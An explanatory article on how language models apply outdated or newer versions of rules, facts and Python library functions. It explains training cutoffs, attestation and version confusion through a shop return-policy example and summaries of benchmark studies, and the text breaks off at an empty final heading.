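# How language models handle rules that were revised after most of their training text was written

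## Rule versions, training cutoffs and the two ways to apply the wrong version

Legislatures amend statutes, medical societies rewrite guidelines, programmers rename functions and shops change their return policies. Each revision leaves behind text, often years of it, that quotes or explains the old wording. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns rules from such text, and much of the text about a given rule may predate its latest revision. The model can therefore fluently state a rule that was correct some years ago to a user who has no way of noticing that it has changed.

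A model can also make the opposite mistake of always applying the latest version of a rule, even though old rules often still govern old events. Researchers have found both kinds of error, so it helps to distinguish a few dates and versions from the start.

### How a model comes to hold a rule

Developers train a language model on a very large collection of text by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts each next piece of text well. Nobody enters rules one by one. If thousands of web pages mention that a certain shop accepts returns within 30 days, training shifts the weights so that "30 days" becomes a likely continuation of a sentence about returning goods to that shop. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights without being given a source.

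Text rarely includes the date when it stopped being true. A 2019 page that gives the 30-day rule has the same effect on a model's weights whether or not the shop later dropped the rule. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) argue that training on web text from many years, mostly without explicit time markers, leaves models with a "chaotic sense of time", so that a model may give an earlier answer even when its training data included the current one.

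A rule can also appear in the prompt, which is all the text a model receives when it is used, including the operator's instructions, the user's question and any attached documents. Text in the prompt affects only the current exchange and does not change the weights. Retrieval means fetching documents when a question is asked and adding them to the prompt. A closed-book test provides no documents or search, so the model can answer only from parametric knowledge. Developers can also replace a single piece of knowledge in the weights after training without retraining the whole model, which is called knowledge editing.

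What a model memorised in training can conflict with information in its prompt. In earlier experiments, researchers put a false fact in the prompt, such as London as the capital of Poland, and checked whether the model gave that answer or the memorised one. Models gave the memorised answer more often when the subject appeared frequently in training text. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) repeated the experiments on more models and found that this effect of frequency varies between models, and that the phrasing of the question can substantially change how often models give each answer.

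### Training cutoffs

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or no text. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 30 April 2026 for the model of that name. Neither model can recall from its weights a rule first written in September 2026.

Anthropic publishes two dates for its models. One is the end of the training data, and the other is a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) defines as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026. For the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of the data at July 2025. Haiku 4.5 may have learned something about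 a rule revised in those five months, but probably not much.

The gap can be far wider for a particular body of text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well various models predicted each version. They called the month a model predicted best its effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The RedPajama models predicted the mid-2019 versions best, even though their developers had included a full copy of Wikipedia from 2023. This happened because web crawls made in 2023 still pick up old copies of Wikipedia pages from across the internet, and developers' duplicate filters miss copies that differ slightly. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training set were versions from before 2023.

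A second comparison in the same study isolates the cause better. The builders of the Pile, another training set, deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on the Pile clearly matched Wikipedia as of that month. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on the Pile with duplicates removed had an earlier effective cutoff. These models are old, and developers may have become better at weighting recent text. But the result is a reason to ask how much training text states a given version of a rule, as well as whether any does.

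Attestation is the amount of training text that states or applies a given version of a rule. The best measurements of its effect concern facts and topics, and their extension to versions of rules is an inference. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, had 38 models list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from very broad ones to ones with fewer than 50 published works, and checked every reference against bibliographic databases. For 16 of the models they fitted the formula

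quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for its share of the training text), α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Size and frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality. Because frequency enters as a logarithm, a rise from 10 works to 100 counts for as much in the formula as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000. A larger model can also make up for thin text to some extent.

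Similarly, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a single fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether OLMo, a model with openly published training data, recalls it. But *LMEnt* (2025), which presents a set of tools for tracing knowledge back to training text, found patterns of learning and forgetting that frequency alone did not explain. The point in training at which a fact first appears may be part of the explanation.

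### Which version governs a case

Suppose a shop has long accepted returns within 30 days. On 10 February it announces that the window will fall to 14 days for purchases made on or after 1 March. The new version's effective date, the date from which it applies, is 1 March. From then on, the 30-day wording is the superseded version, the one a later revision replaced.

A customer buys a kettle on 20 February and brings it back 20 days later, on 12 March. Another buys the same kettle on 10 March and also brings it back after 20 days, on 30 March. The shop should take back the first kettle and refuse the second. The governing version of a rule is the version that applies to the case at hand. For the February kettle, that is still the 30-day rule, so a superseded version can still be the governing one. The two customers are treated differently because their cases have different fact dates, meaning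 the dates of the events in the case, here the purchase.

Finding the fact date takes some reading. If the shop had written that the new window covers all returns requested from 1 March, the date of the request would count and the February customer could not return the purchase. Legal disputes raise the same difficulty over longer periods. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a court deciding a case in 2023 about a guarantee from 2016, with a new body of law taking effect in 2021. The file contains the dates of the judgment, the guarantee and the reform, and the model has to work out which event is decisive.

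The legal default in such cases is non-retroactivity, which means that a new rule governs what happens after it takes effect and the old rule still governs what happened before. *Non-Retroactivity as a General Principle of Law* (Kryvoi and Matos, 2021), a survey of national and international law, concludes that this default is firm in criminal law but weaker elsewhere, since states can adopt retroactive administrative regulations for legitimate policy reasons.

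A model that knows the decisive date still has to match it to a version of the rule. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on Chinese statutes. One task gave a statute's name and a date and asked which version was in force. The best result, from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, was about 61%. The same model in the same setting reached 93% when the question named a version and asked only whether it was in force on the given date. Some of that gap arises because guessing succeeds much more often on a yes-or-no question, but naming the right version unprompted does seem to be harder. To decide a case, a model would also have to identify the statute and the relevant date, both of which the question supplied here.

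### One shop, four situations

Suppose the shop hands its customer chat to a language model. Four quite different things can now happen with the return window.

The revision may have come after the training cutoff. If the training text ends in December, before the shop announced the 14-day rule, the model has not learned that rule, so rewording the question will not bring it out. Without outside text, the model can give the buyer of the March kettle the 30-day rule, or it can say that its information may be out of date.

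The revision may also have come before the cutoff but be described in little of the training text. Suppose the data runs to the end of April, and by then a notice on the shop's website and a handful of forum posts mention 14 days, while years of pages mention 30. A wrong answer is harder to diagnose in this case. The model may not have learned the new rule well enough to use it, or it may be able to produce the new rule but still give the old one by default. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities for facts about office holders by adding a date to the question and checking whether the newer name then becomes the more likely answer. If it does, the model had already learned the newer name, and a better question may be enough to recover it.

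The shop can also supply the new rule at run time by writing the 14-day policy into the prompt. It then matters much less whether the model learned the revision in training, provided that it follows the prompt instead of the old 30-day policy. The shop should test whether it does, including late in a long conversation or when a customer insists on the old rule.

The buyer of the February kettle is entitled to 30 days under the old policy. A model with no information about the revision will get this right by luck, while one that has the new policy can wrongly apply it. Even a carefully updated prompt can cause this error if the shop replaces the old policy with the new one and leaves out the effective date, because the prompt no longer contains the text that governs the purchase. It is safer to include both versions in the prompt, each with the dates of the purchases it covers.

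### Stale errors and newer-version errors

A stale error means applying a superseded version of a rule where a newer one governs, such as taking back the March kettle on day 20. A newer-version error means applying the newest version where an older one governs, such as refusing the February kettle on day 20. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a study of German statutes, uses two related terms, "post-cutoff staleness" and "recency bias". Post-cutoff staleness is narrower than stale error, which can also involve a revision from well before the cutoff. Recency bias implies a tendency in the model or the search system, whereas a newer-version error is a wrong answer regardless of its cause. For example, the shop's overwritten prompt would produce one even if the model had no bias.

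A test that looks for only one of these errors can be very misleading. Suppose there are three models and 100 customers who are each on day 20 after buying a kettle. Half bought theirs in February and half in March.

| Imaginary model | Correct on 50 February purchases | Correct on 50 March purchases | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always applies 30 days | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Always applies 14 days | 0 | 50 | 50 |
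| Chooses by purchase date | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A test that asks only about March purchases cannot distinguish a model that always applies the newest rule from one that reads the dates, because both score perfectly. A test that asks only about February purchases has the same problem with a model that always applies the old rule. Pooling the two groups doesn't help much, since both one-rule models get 50, the same as a coin flip would on average. Testers need to report the score for each group separately. Huang and colleagues make the same point about court cases, where good results under new law can mask failures under old law.

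The cases also have to be ones in which the old and new rules give different results. Only returns between day 15 and day 30 meet this condition. A kettle returned on day 10 is inside both windows, so "accepted" is correct under either rule and doesn't show which one the model applied. Prior and colleagues had legal experts screen their machine-written questions partly for this reason, and the experts removed those with the same result under the old and new provisions.

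How much harm each error does depends on the setting. By April the shop has no February purchases left inside a 30-day window, so a model that always applies the newest rule does no further harm, but a court may need the old law for years.

### Age and attestation

One version of a rule is better attested than another if more of the training text states or applies it. This is different from being older, which means only that the version came into force earlier, so describing the stale error as a preference for old rules confuses the two properties.

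The older version of a text is often also the one mentioned most, because it has had longer to spread. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) checked this for medical research by searching the public training data of OLMo 2 for the titles of systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the evidence on medical questions and often updates its reviews. The number of mentions fell almost steadily from the earliest reviews to the latest. If a model trained on such data repeats an old conclusion, the conclusion's age and its number of mentions explain the error equally well.

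The older version of a rule is not always the one mentioned more often in the training text. People rarely write about an ordinary 30-day return window. Suppose the cut to 14 days angers customers, newspapers report it, and the shop overwrites its own policy page, so that later web crawls copy only the new wording. Within weeks, more pages may mention 14 days than ever mentioned 30. If frequency of mention decides the answer, a model trained on this text will lean towards 14 days and tend to refuse the February kettle. If age itself decides it, the model will lean towards 30 days and tend to accept the March one. The cases ahead separate the effects of age and frequency, because some of the revisions in them were written about widely and others hardly at all.

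## Changed facts: what general tests of outdated knowledge show, and why an old answer persists

Who leads a government is an easier question than which version of a law applies. It has one right answer for any date, public records show when that answer changed, and nobody has to interpret it. Much of the research on outdated knowledge therefore concerns facts of this kind. This research covers changes that came after a model's training cutoff and changes that the training text already describes alongside the older answer.

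### Old answers and invented ones

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, used dated entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, to write 3,511 queries asking who held a position in a given year. They tested six fairly small models (2 to 9 billion parameters) on these queries and, for each model, identified the queries whose correct answer was someone who took the post after that model's cutoff.

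A model can get such a query wrong in several ways. It can name the person in office at the cutoff, which is the best it could do from memory. It can name someone who had already left by then, and Elbadry and colleagues reserve the term "stale recall" for this case. Or it can give a name that matches nobody on the list of holders, which they count as an invention, or confabulation. Their counts of wrong answers were:

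| Model | Cutoff | Named the holder at the cutoff | Named someone who had left before the cutoff | Name matched no holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Sept 2022 | 165 | 190 | 864 |
| Mistral 7B | Sept 2023 | 46 | 58 | 395 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dec 2023 | 81 | 76 | 332 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 19 | 18 | 226 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 56 | 71 | 135 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 29 | 41 | 187 |

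Inventions outnumber real former holders in every row, though only just for Gemma 2 9B. These are small models, and larger ones may well invent less. In the middle columns, the six models named a real former holder 850 times, and in 454 of those cases the person had left office before the training data ended. A change of holder after the cutoff can't explain those 454 answers, because a later holder had already taken office.

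Stale recalls are also harder to catch than inventions. A common safeguard is to distrust an answer when the model's probabilities are spread over many possible words, which researchers measure as entropy. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale recalls and 2.93 for inventions. A threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of stale recalls. The model tends to give an old answer with some confidence because the answer was once true and the model learned it properly.

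### Whether a model's internal state shows that a fact has expired

Elbadry and colleagues trained a linear probe for each model to detect whether the answer to a query had changed since the cutoff. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers a model computes at its layers as it processes a question, with the weights fitted on labelled examples.

A probe like this could score well just by detecting a late year in the question, because only questions about years after the cutoff can have expired answers. The researchers therefore restricted the test to post-cutoff years, in which some posts had changed hands and others had not. They report AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen expired case above a randomly chosen unexpired one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored 0.94 to 0.98 without the restriction and 0.83 to 0.95 with it (the abstract gives 0.80 to 0.93).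 Existing methods based on confidence or correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.57 on the same questions.

It is surprising that the probe works, since the model has seen no text about changes made after its cutoff. Perhaps the probe detects how likely a fact is to have changed. A prime minister near the end of a long term, for example, is more likely to have been replaced than one who has just won an election. Such a signal would still help in deciding when to search the web, but we can't assume that a similar one exists for rules. Statutes have no term of office, and in all four kinds of fact tested, one holder clearly replaces another.

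In a further experiment, the researchers gave pairs of models with different cutoffs the same questions about posts whose holders had changed between the two dates. The probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the labels for each probe depended on its own model's cutoff, so a probe could have learned roughly where that date falls.

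Whatever the signal is, it has little effect on the models' answers. Removing it from Llama 2's internal state changed none of 300 answers.

### Why the more frequent answer wins

The way models are trained explains why they can recall an outdated fact even when their training text included the updated one. During training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average penalty.

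Take the shop that cut its return window from 30 days to 14, and suppose that 1,000 training documents state the window. The old rule appears in 900 of them and the new one in 100. Suppose also that the sentences are otherwise alike, so that nothing in them indicates which number comes next. If the model gives "30" the probability q and "14" the remaining 1 − q, its average penalty is

−0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q)

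This is smallest at q = 0.9. A higher q would slightly reduce the loss on each of the 900 documents, but the total increase on the other 100 would be larger than the total reduction. The model that predicts this text best therefore gives the old rule a probability of 0.9, and the calculation is the same whichever rule is in force today.

The way software turns probabilities into an answer can widen the gap between the old and new answers. If it picks each piece of text at random, in proportion to its probability, about 90 customers in 100 get "30 days" and 10 get "14 days". An operator who wants consistent replies may instead have the software always choose the likeliest piece. Then all 100 customers get "30 days", although only 90% of the documents give that answer. The same would happen if 510 documents gave the old rule and 490 gave the new one. A model that never mentions the new rule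 may therefore still have learned it.

Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Facts Change*, found many cases that fit this description. They collected facts that had changed before each model's cutoff, using dated announcements from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and disease reports from the World Health Organization. Some of these facts are close to rules, such as how many days of past data an Amazon call-centre service lets customers look up. The 12 models answered 12% to 51% of the open questions correctly, and 53% to 76% when given answer options. In 32% to 45% of cases, a model gave an outdated answer to the open question but picked the current one from the list.

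Guessing accounts for some of that improvement. But the researchers used older, once-valid answers as the wrong options wherever they had enough of them, so a model with a fixed preference for the old answer could usually have chosen it. Models also often gave outdated answers in *EvoWiki* (2025), a test that separates changed facts from stable ones.

### How a date or a source shifts the odds

A date in the question can make the new rule the more likely answer even though the model has learned nothing new. Suppose 80 of the 100 documents that state the new rule mention the year of the change, but only 18 of the 900 that state the old rule do. If the question also mentions that year, the relevant documents are the 98 that include it. Of these, 80 state the new rule, so its probability rises from 0.10 to about 0.82.

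The odds in favor of the new rule start at 1 to 9. The year is 40 times as common in new documents (80%) as in old ones (2%), so including it in the question raises the odds to 40 to 9. The date helps much less if few pages carry one. If only 10 of the new documents included the year, the comparison would be 10 against 18, and a model that always gives the most likely answer would still give 30 days. Naming a source can help in the same way, because a question that quotes the heading of the shop's redesigned returns page resembles copies of that page more than it resembles old forum posts.

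In 2024, Zhao and colleagues tested which year's facts a model's answers match best. They built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2, which has a training cutoff of September 2022, scored best against the answers for 2019. The largest version scored 17.2 out of 100 for word overlap with the 2022 answers. When the researchers added "as of year 2022" to each question and put five examples with 2022 answers before the question, the score rose to 27.4.

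The model's score against the best-matching answer from any year fell only slightly, from 55.9 to 54.1, so the new prompt mainly changed which year's answer the model gave. Still, 27.4 is a low score, probably because the training text contained little about 2022.

### What the example leaves out

Real training documents don't all influence a model equally. Developers filter out some sources and repeat others, and one page that announces a change may teach a model more than ten that mention a number in passing. For example, an announcement that says "The window was 30 days and is now 14" states both rules and shows which one replaced the other.

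The order of training may also matter, because each document changes the weights left by earlier ones. Recent text may have more influence if it comes last, but it may still fail to replace an old answer. The closest evidence is from *Carpe Diem* (2023), which tested models that continued training on newer versions of Wikipedia. The models had particular trouble updating numbers and dates, because learning the new value changed the weights too little to displace the old one. This is an early result on models that are now old, but it is relevant to rules because many revisions change only a number.

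In post-training, developers train a model further on example answers and feedback after it has learned from the bulk of the text. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on 5,000 questions with answers for 2022. It then scored 27.9 on the 2022 answers, slightly more than with the dated prompt, although the questions no longer contained a date. When they instead trained a model further on Natural Questions, an ordinary set of questions and answers, its answers moved towards 2017. They suspect that much of the information in that set dates from around then. Developers can therefore shift a model towards an older year without intending to.

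For all these reasons 0.9 is a rough starting point, and a real model could end up on either side of it.

### Effective cutoffs

The 900 documents with the old rule may themselves be recent, because web crawls keep picking up outdated copies of pages. Such copies gave some models an effective cutoff for Wikipedia years before their stated cutoff.

In another case from Cheng and colleagues, the developers of the Falcon models left all of wikipedia.org out of a training set called RefinedWeb. A model trained only on that set still predicted Wikipedia pages, and it predicted the versions from around January 2020 best. The filter excluded pages only by address, so copies of the articles on other websites remained in the set.

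With newspaper articles, by contrast, the effective cutoff matched the stated one. Models whose training text ended in early 2020 predicted *New York Times* articles about equally well up to that point and worse afterwards. A newspaper adds new articles and mostly leaves the old ones alone, whereas a Wikipedia page keeps its title while its text changes. Rules are more like Wikipedia pages, so a model can answer many questions about a given month's news and still reproduce a statute as it stood three years earlier.

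A bigger model doesn't solve this. Cheng and colleagues compared models of different sizes trained on the same text. One family ranged from under half a billion to 12 billion parameters, and another from 7 to 65 billion. Within each family, all sizes had the same effective cutoff.

### Estimating the boundary from outside

Cheng and colleagues needed a model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, estimated the boundary from answers alone. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news articles published from 2021 to 2025. The researchers checked the questions by hand and kept 1,713, roughly seven for each week, dropping those they judged answerable without having seen the news. One question was the date of a certain actor's death. The same model that drafted the questions scored each tested model's answers from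 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct answer.

The researchers then ordered the scores by date and looked for sudden drops. Their algorithm cuts the series into stretches with different averages and applies a fixed penalty for every extra cut, so it adds one only where the average changes enough to outweigh the penalty. They recorded refusals separately, because developers can train a model to decline questions about events after a declared date even if its training text included some of the news.

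For xAI's Grok 4, the average was 1.67 until mid-November 2024 and then fell, in line with the company's declared cutoff of November 2024. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the average fell in September 2023, ten months before the cutoff that Pęzik and colleagues list for it. When they asked the model for its cutoff, its answer was September 2021. Testing a model is clearly a more reliable way to find its cutoff than asking it.

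Claude Sonnet 4 had two breaks. It averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. At least 13 models, from nine companies, show a break in the same two weeks of February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs reflect separate stages of training. That may be true of some models, but nine companies' training schedules seem unlikely to coincide so closely. Harder questions from that month on, or a change in the web text available to everyone, would be a simpler explanation. The last break is probably the better guide to where the data ends.

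A correct estimate of a model's training cutoff shows that the model has seen text from a certain month, but there may still be too little of that text to outweigh the old version of a rule. Accuracy also declines gradually on newer clinical guidelines and newer versions of software libraries. For the libraries, *LibEvoBench* (2026) traces the errors to models confusing versions rather than inventing answers.

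Pęzik and colleagues did come across one revised rule. They asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers warranted action. The model's answer relied on higher, outdated US thresholds and gave no indication that the information might be old. The European Union had set its limit at 15 in February 2024, after the model's cutoff.

### Nostalgia, neophilia and misleading context

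Tests so far have mostly checked for answers that are too old. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) described two opposite tendencies, which they called nostalgia (over-reliance on historical data) and neophilia (too much emphasis on what is new). Their benchmark, FreshBench, uses forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known, such as a president's approval rating on a certain day. They compared each model's accuracy on questions that closed in the 20 months before its release with its accuracy on questions from three earlier periods. They counted higher accuracy on the earlier questions as nostalgia and higher accuracy on the later ones as neophilia.

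Nostalgia was the most common result among the 30 or so models, and neophilia was the least common. The advantage on old questions also tended to grow as the questions got older.

This is weaker evidence for stale errors than the names suggest. Zhu, Chen and colleagues treated a model's release date as its cutoff, although training data usually ends months earlier. Some of the "recent" questions therefore concerned events the model could not have read about. The study also compared accuracy on different questions. Lower accuracy on recent ones shows that a model knows less about that period, but not that it would choose an old answer over a new one if it had learned both.

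*EvolveBench*, by Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025), comes closer to testing both errors. Each question gives a date, and some include a passage from the wrong period. In one, the model has to name the US president on 11 July 2007 but is given a text about Donald Trump's election in November 2024. Answering "Donald Trump" is the factual equivalent of a newer-version error. Other questions are about the end of 2024 and come with a text about an earlier office holder, which could lead to a stale error.

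In a closer comparison of five models, the passage that was too new lowered accuracy by 47.7% on average, and the outdated one by 18.2%. Some of this difference may arise because several of the models had cutoffs well before the end of 2024, so they probably knew fewer of the current answers and their accuracy on those had less room to fall. For the two best performers, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, scores with the two kinds of passage were within five points of each other. Other models did far worse with text that was too new. Microsoft's Phi-4 copied its answer from the passage in 78% of cases.

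Dates inside the passage made GPT-4o less likely to copy an answer from a passage that was too new. When the researchers removed the dates, the share of copied answers rose from 15% to 40%. A model that mildly prefers old facts from its memory can thus make the opposite mistake when given a new text without a date.

### When the answer key is out of date

Tests of factual knowledge also go out of date. SelfAware, a question set released in 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so it marks a model wrong for answering India. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) selected questions whose answers can change from five widely used benchmarks and compared the benchmarks' answers with current ones found by searching the web. By 19 July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the benchmarks' answers to those questions were out of date.

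The upper figure may be too high. It comes from BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions from 2019, and it seems unlikely that nearly two thirds of the answers changed in six years. An automated search supplied the current answers, and human reviewers found that about 90% of the ones they checked matched the evidence, so some of the apparent changes are probably search errors. The figures for the other four benchmarks are between 24% and 37%.

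An outdated answer key most lowers the scores of models with recent knowledge. GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark, compared with 9% to 15% for the older Llama 2 7B. A developer who relied on these scores could conclude that an update had made a model worse.

BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question, and many of the passages are as old as the answers. Without the passages, Qwen 2.5 7B's answers matched the current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the old answer key. When the passages were included, its answers matched the old key 12.2 points more often than the current facts.

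## Python libraries: which version of a function models write from memory

Software libraries resemble rules more closely than facts about office holders do, and they are also easy to check. A library is a collection of functions that programmers call from their own code. Each call must match the function's name and its inputs, called parameters. Together, the names and parameters make up the library's API (application programming interface). Because maintainers publish every version of a library, researchers can establish exactly which calls were valid in each one. They can also run a model's code under a given version to see whether it works, which they can't do with a statute.

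### Deprecation and pinned versions

Before deleting a function, maintainers generally deprecate it, which means announcing that programmers should stop using it, and they usually name a replacement. The maintainers of PyTorch, a machine learning library, have done this twice with one function for solving equations. They deprecated `torch.gels` in August 2019 in favour of `torch.lstsq`, and deprecated that in June 2021 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

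A deprecated function often keeps working for a while. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (He and Xiao, 2026) traced 830 deprecated functions, methods and classes in 33 libraries. The study prepared a working call to each one and ran it unchanged under successive releases. After the deprecation was announced, 68.6% of the old calls still ran. When a model writes a deprecated call, the code will therefore often run without an error, though it may give a warning.

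Many projects also stay on an old version deliberately. A programmer can pin a library to one version by writing, for example, `numpy==1.26.4` in the project's list of requirements. The project then keeps using that version even after the maintainers release newer ones. *LibEvoBench*, which draws on about 70,000 such lists from public code, found that many pinned versions were well behind the latest release.

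A model can make a stale error by writing a removed function into a project that uses the newest release. It can also make a newer-version error by writing a function added last month into a project pinned to a 2022 release.

### Old code brings out old functions

In an early study, *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024), Wang, Huang and colleagues collected 145 pairs of a deprecated function and its replacement from eight Python libraries. They searched public code and found 9,022 outdated pieces, which called a deprecated function, and 19,103 up-to-date ones, which called a replacement. They cut each piece off just before the call and had seven models, including CodeLlama and GPT-3.5, write the next line.

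Only 9% to 23% of the models' completions used either the deprecated function or its replacement, and of these, 25% to 37% used the deprecated one. That rate depends on the mix of code in the test, because the models chose the deprecated function 70% to 90% of the time in outdated code and 9% to 18% of the time in up-to-date code.

For the six models whose probabilities were available, the researchers also compared the probabilities of the deprecated name and its replacement at the point where the code broke off. On average, the deprecated name was more likely after outdated code, and the replacement was more likely after up-to-date code. The models had evidently learned both names, and the surrounding code shifted the odds between them, much as a year in a question can shift the odds between a 30-day and a 14-day return window.

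Some of this may be memorisation. All the code was public, so a model may have seen the function it was completing and reproduced the original line. That can't explain the 9% to 18%, because the original line in those cases contained the replacement. The 9% to 18% is therefore better evidence that models fall back on old functions without being prompted to.

The rates also differed between libraries. They were below 20% for NumPy, a library for numerical work, and roughly 50% to 70% for PyTorch. Wang and colleagues suggest that PyTorch was harder because it had moved many functions to a new place without changing how programmers use them, so the code around an old call looks like the code around a new one. This explanation fits only some of the other libraries. Of the eight libraries, the plotting library seaborn had the least similarity between old and new code, but the models still used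 its deprecated functions about 20% to 60% of the time.

### Asking for a particular version

A programmer can tell the model which version the project uses. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 328 problems that each name a version, and runs the models' answers under that version. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models could have seen them in training. When one problem asked for a plot with seaborn 0.13.0, GPT-4o mini used the parameter `bw`, which that version had deprecated in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

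The best models of the time solved 48% to 51% of the problems. Scores rose considerably when a model could see the error from a failed test and try again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, improved from 49% to 66%. Newer models would probably do better. A model can also fail these tests through an ordinary programming mistake, so the scores do not measure only confusion over versions.

According to *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), models also often failed to follow instructions about versions on two other benchmarks, VersiCode and LibEvolutionEval. *LibEvoBench* criticises VersiCode for checking answers by matching strings of text, and LibEvolutionEval for mostly testing functions that never changed.

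### How LibEvoBench works

*LibEvoBench*, from June 2026, covers ten versions each of PyTorch and NumPy and nine of SciPy, a library for scientific computing. It has about 124,000 questions, and the researchers put them to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. There are three tasks:

| Task | What the model receives | What it has to write |
|---|---|---|
| API calling | Real code from a project with a pinned version, with one call removed | The missing call |
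| API identification | A library version, a module and a description that leaves out the function's name | The name |
| Signature recall | A library version and a function's full name | All the function's parameters |

The first task has four forms. In the first, the model sees only the code. The second adds a description of the missing function, and the third also adds the library version. In the fourth, the model gets the function's name and the version and only has to supply the parameters.

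The most important comparison is between stable functions, which have the same parameters in every version covered, and evolving functions, which are added, removed or given different parameters between versions. An answer counts as anachronistic if it was valid in some other version of the library but not in the one requested.

The overall score rewards a model for doing well on both groups of functions. If S is its score on stable functions in a given version and E its score on evolving ones, the two are combined as

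B = 2SE / (S + E)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A model with 100 on stable functions and 50 on evolving ones gets 67, where an ordinary average would give 75. The final score is

mean(B) − ½ · sd(E) − ½ · A

where the mean and the standard deviation (sd) run over versions and A is the percentage of anachronistic answers on evolving functions. The researchers calculate this for each library and task and average the results. GPT-5.4, the top model, averaged 92.0 on stable functions and 86.4 on evolving ones, which gives a B of about 89.1. It lost 2.0 points for uneven results across versions and 1.0 for anachronisms, and ended at 86.0 after rounding and averaging. GPT-5.5 scored 85.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 81.0.

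### The decline towards recent versions

Scores on stable functions are nearly the same for old and new releases. Scores on evolving functions fall towards the newest ones. The main test gave models no reasoning budget, meaning no room to write out intermediate steps before answering, so the researchers repeated the PyTorch questions with one for three of the models. This table shows how many points lower the models scored on evolving functions than on stable ones:

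| Model | Oldest release, no reasoning | Newest release, no reasoning | Oldest release, with reasoning | Newest release, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.5 | 24.8 | 5.2 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.5 | 20.2 | 5.5 | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 10.9 |

Reasoning narrows the gap by at most about three points, and the gap still grows almost as much between the oldest and newest releases as it does without reasoning.

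The paper's introduction puts the gap that remains in the best models across all three libraries at 7 to 10 points, without naming a measure. Its results section, in a discussion of the average over the three tasks, gives 5 to 10 points for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6. The leaderboard averages, which also include the form of API calling that asks only for parameters, give gaps of 5.6 points for GPT-5.4, 6.2 for GPT-5.5 and 6.9 for Sonnet 4.6, so the introduction's range looks too high for these models. The gap also varies widely by task and library. GPT-5.5 lost only 1.4 points when filling in missing PyTorch calls, but 18.9 when listing the parameters of SciPy functions.

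Training cutoffs affect how well models handle the newest releases, but an appendix shows that the decline starts well before the cutoff. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 all have cutoffs later than every release in the test, and their gaps still widen towards the newest ones. For models with a cutoff inside the range, scores on evolving functions fell by 4.8 points over the releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. The researchers attribute the decline to how much code using each version existed by the time of training, which amounts to attestation.

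They also argue that closeness to the cutoff would have lowered the scores on stable functions too. But a stable function is the same in old and new releases, so a model can get it right from years of earlier code without having seen the newest release. Closeness to the cutoff is also hard to separate from low attestation, because a release from shortly before the cutoff has had little time to appear in other people's code. Low attestation is a plausible explanation, but the study did not count how much training text there was for each version.

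Two kinds of failure probably contribute to the decline. Some evolving functions are new, and a model may not know them because it has seen little code that uses them. Stale errors occur only with the functions that have changed, where the model knows the old parameters better than the new ones.

### What the version label and the description add

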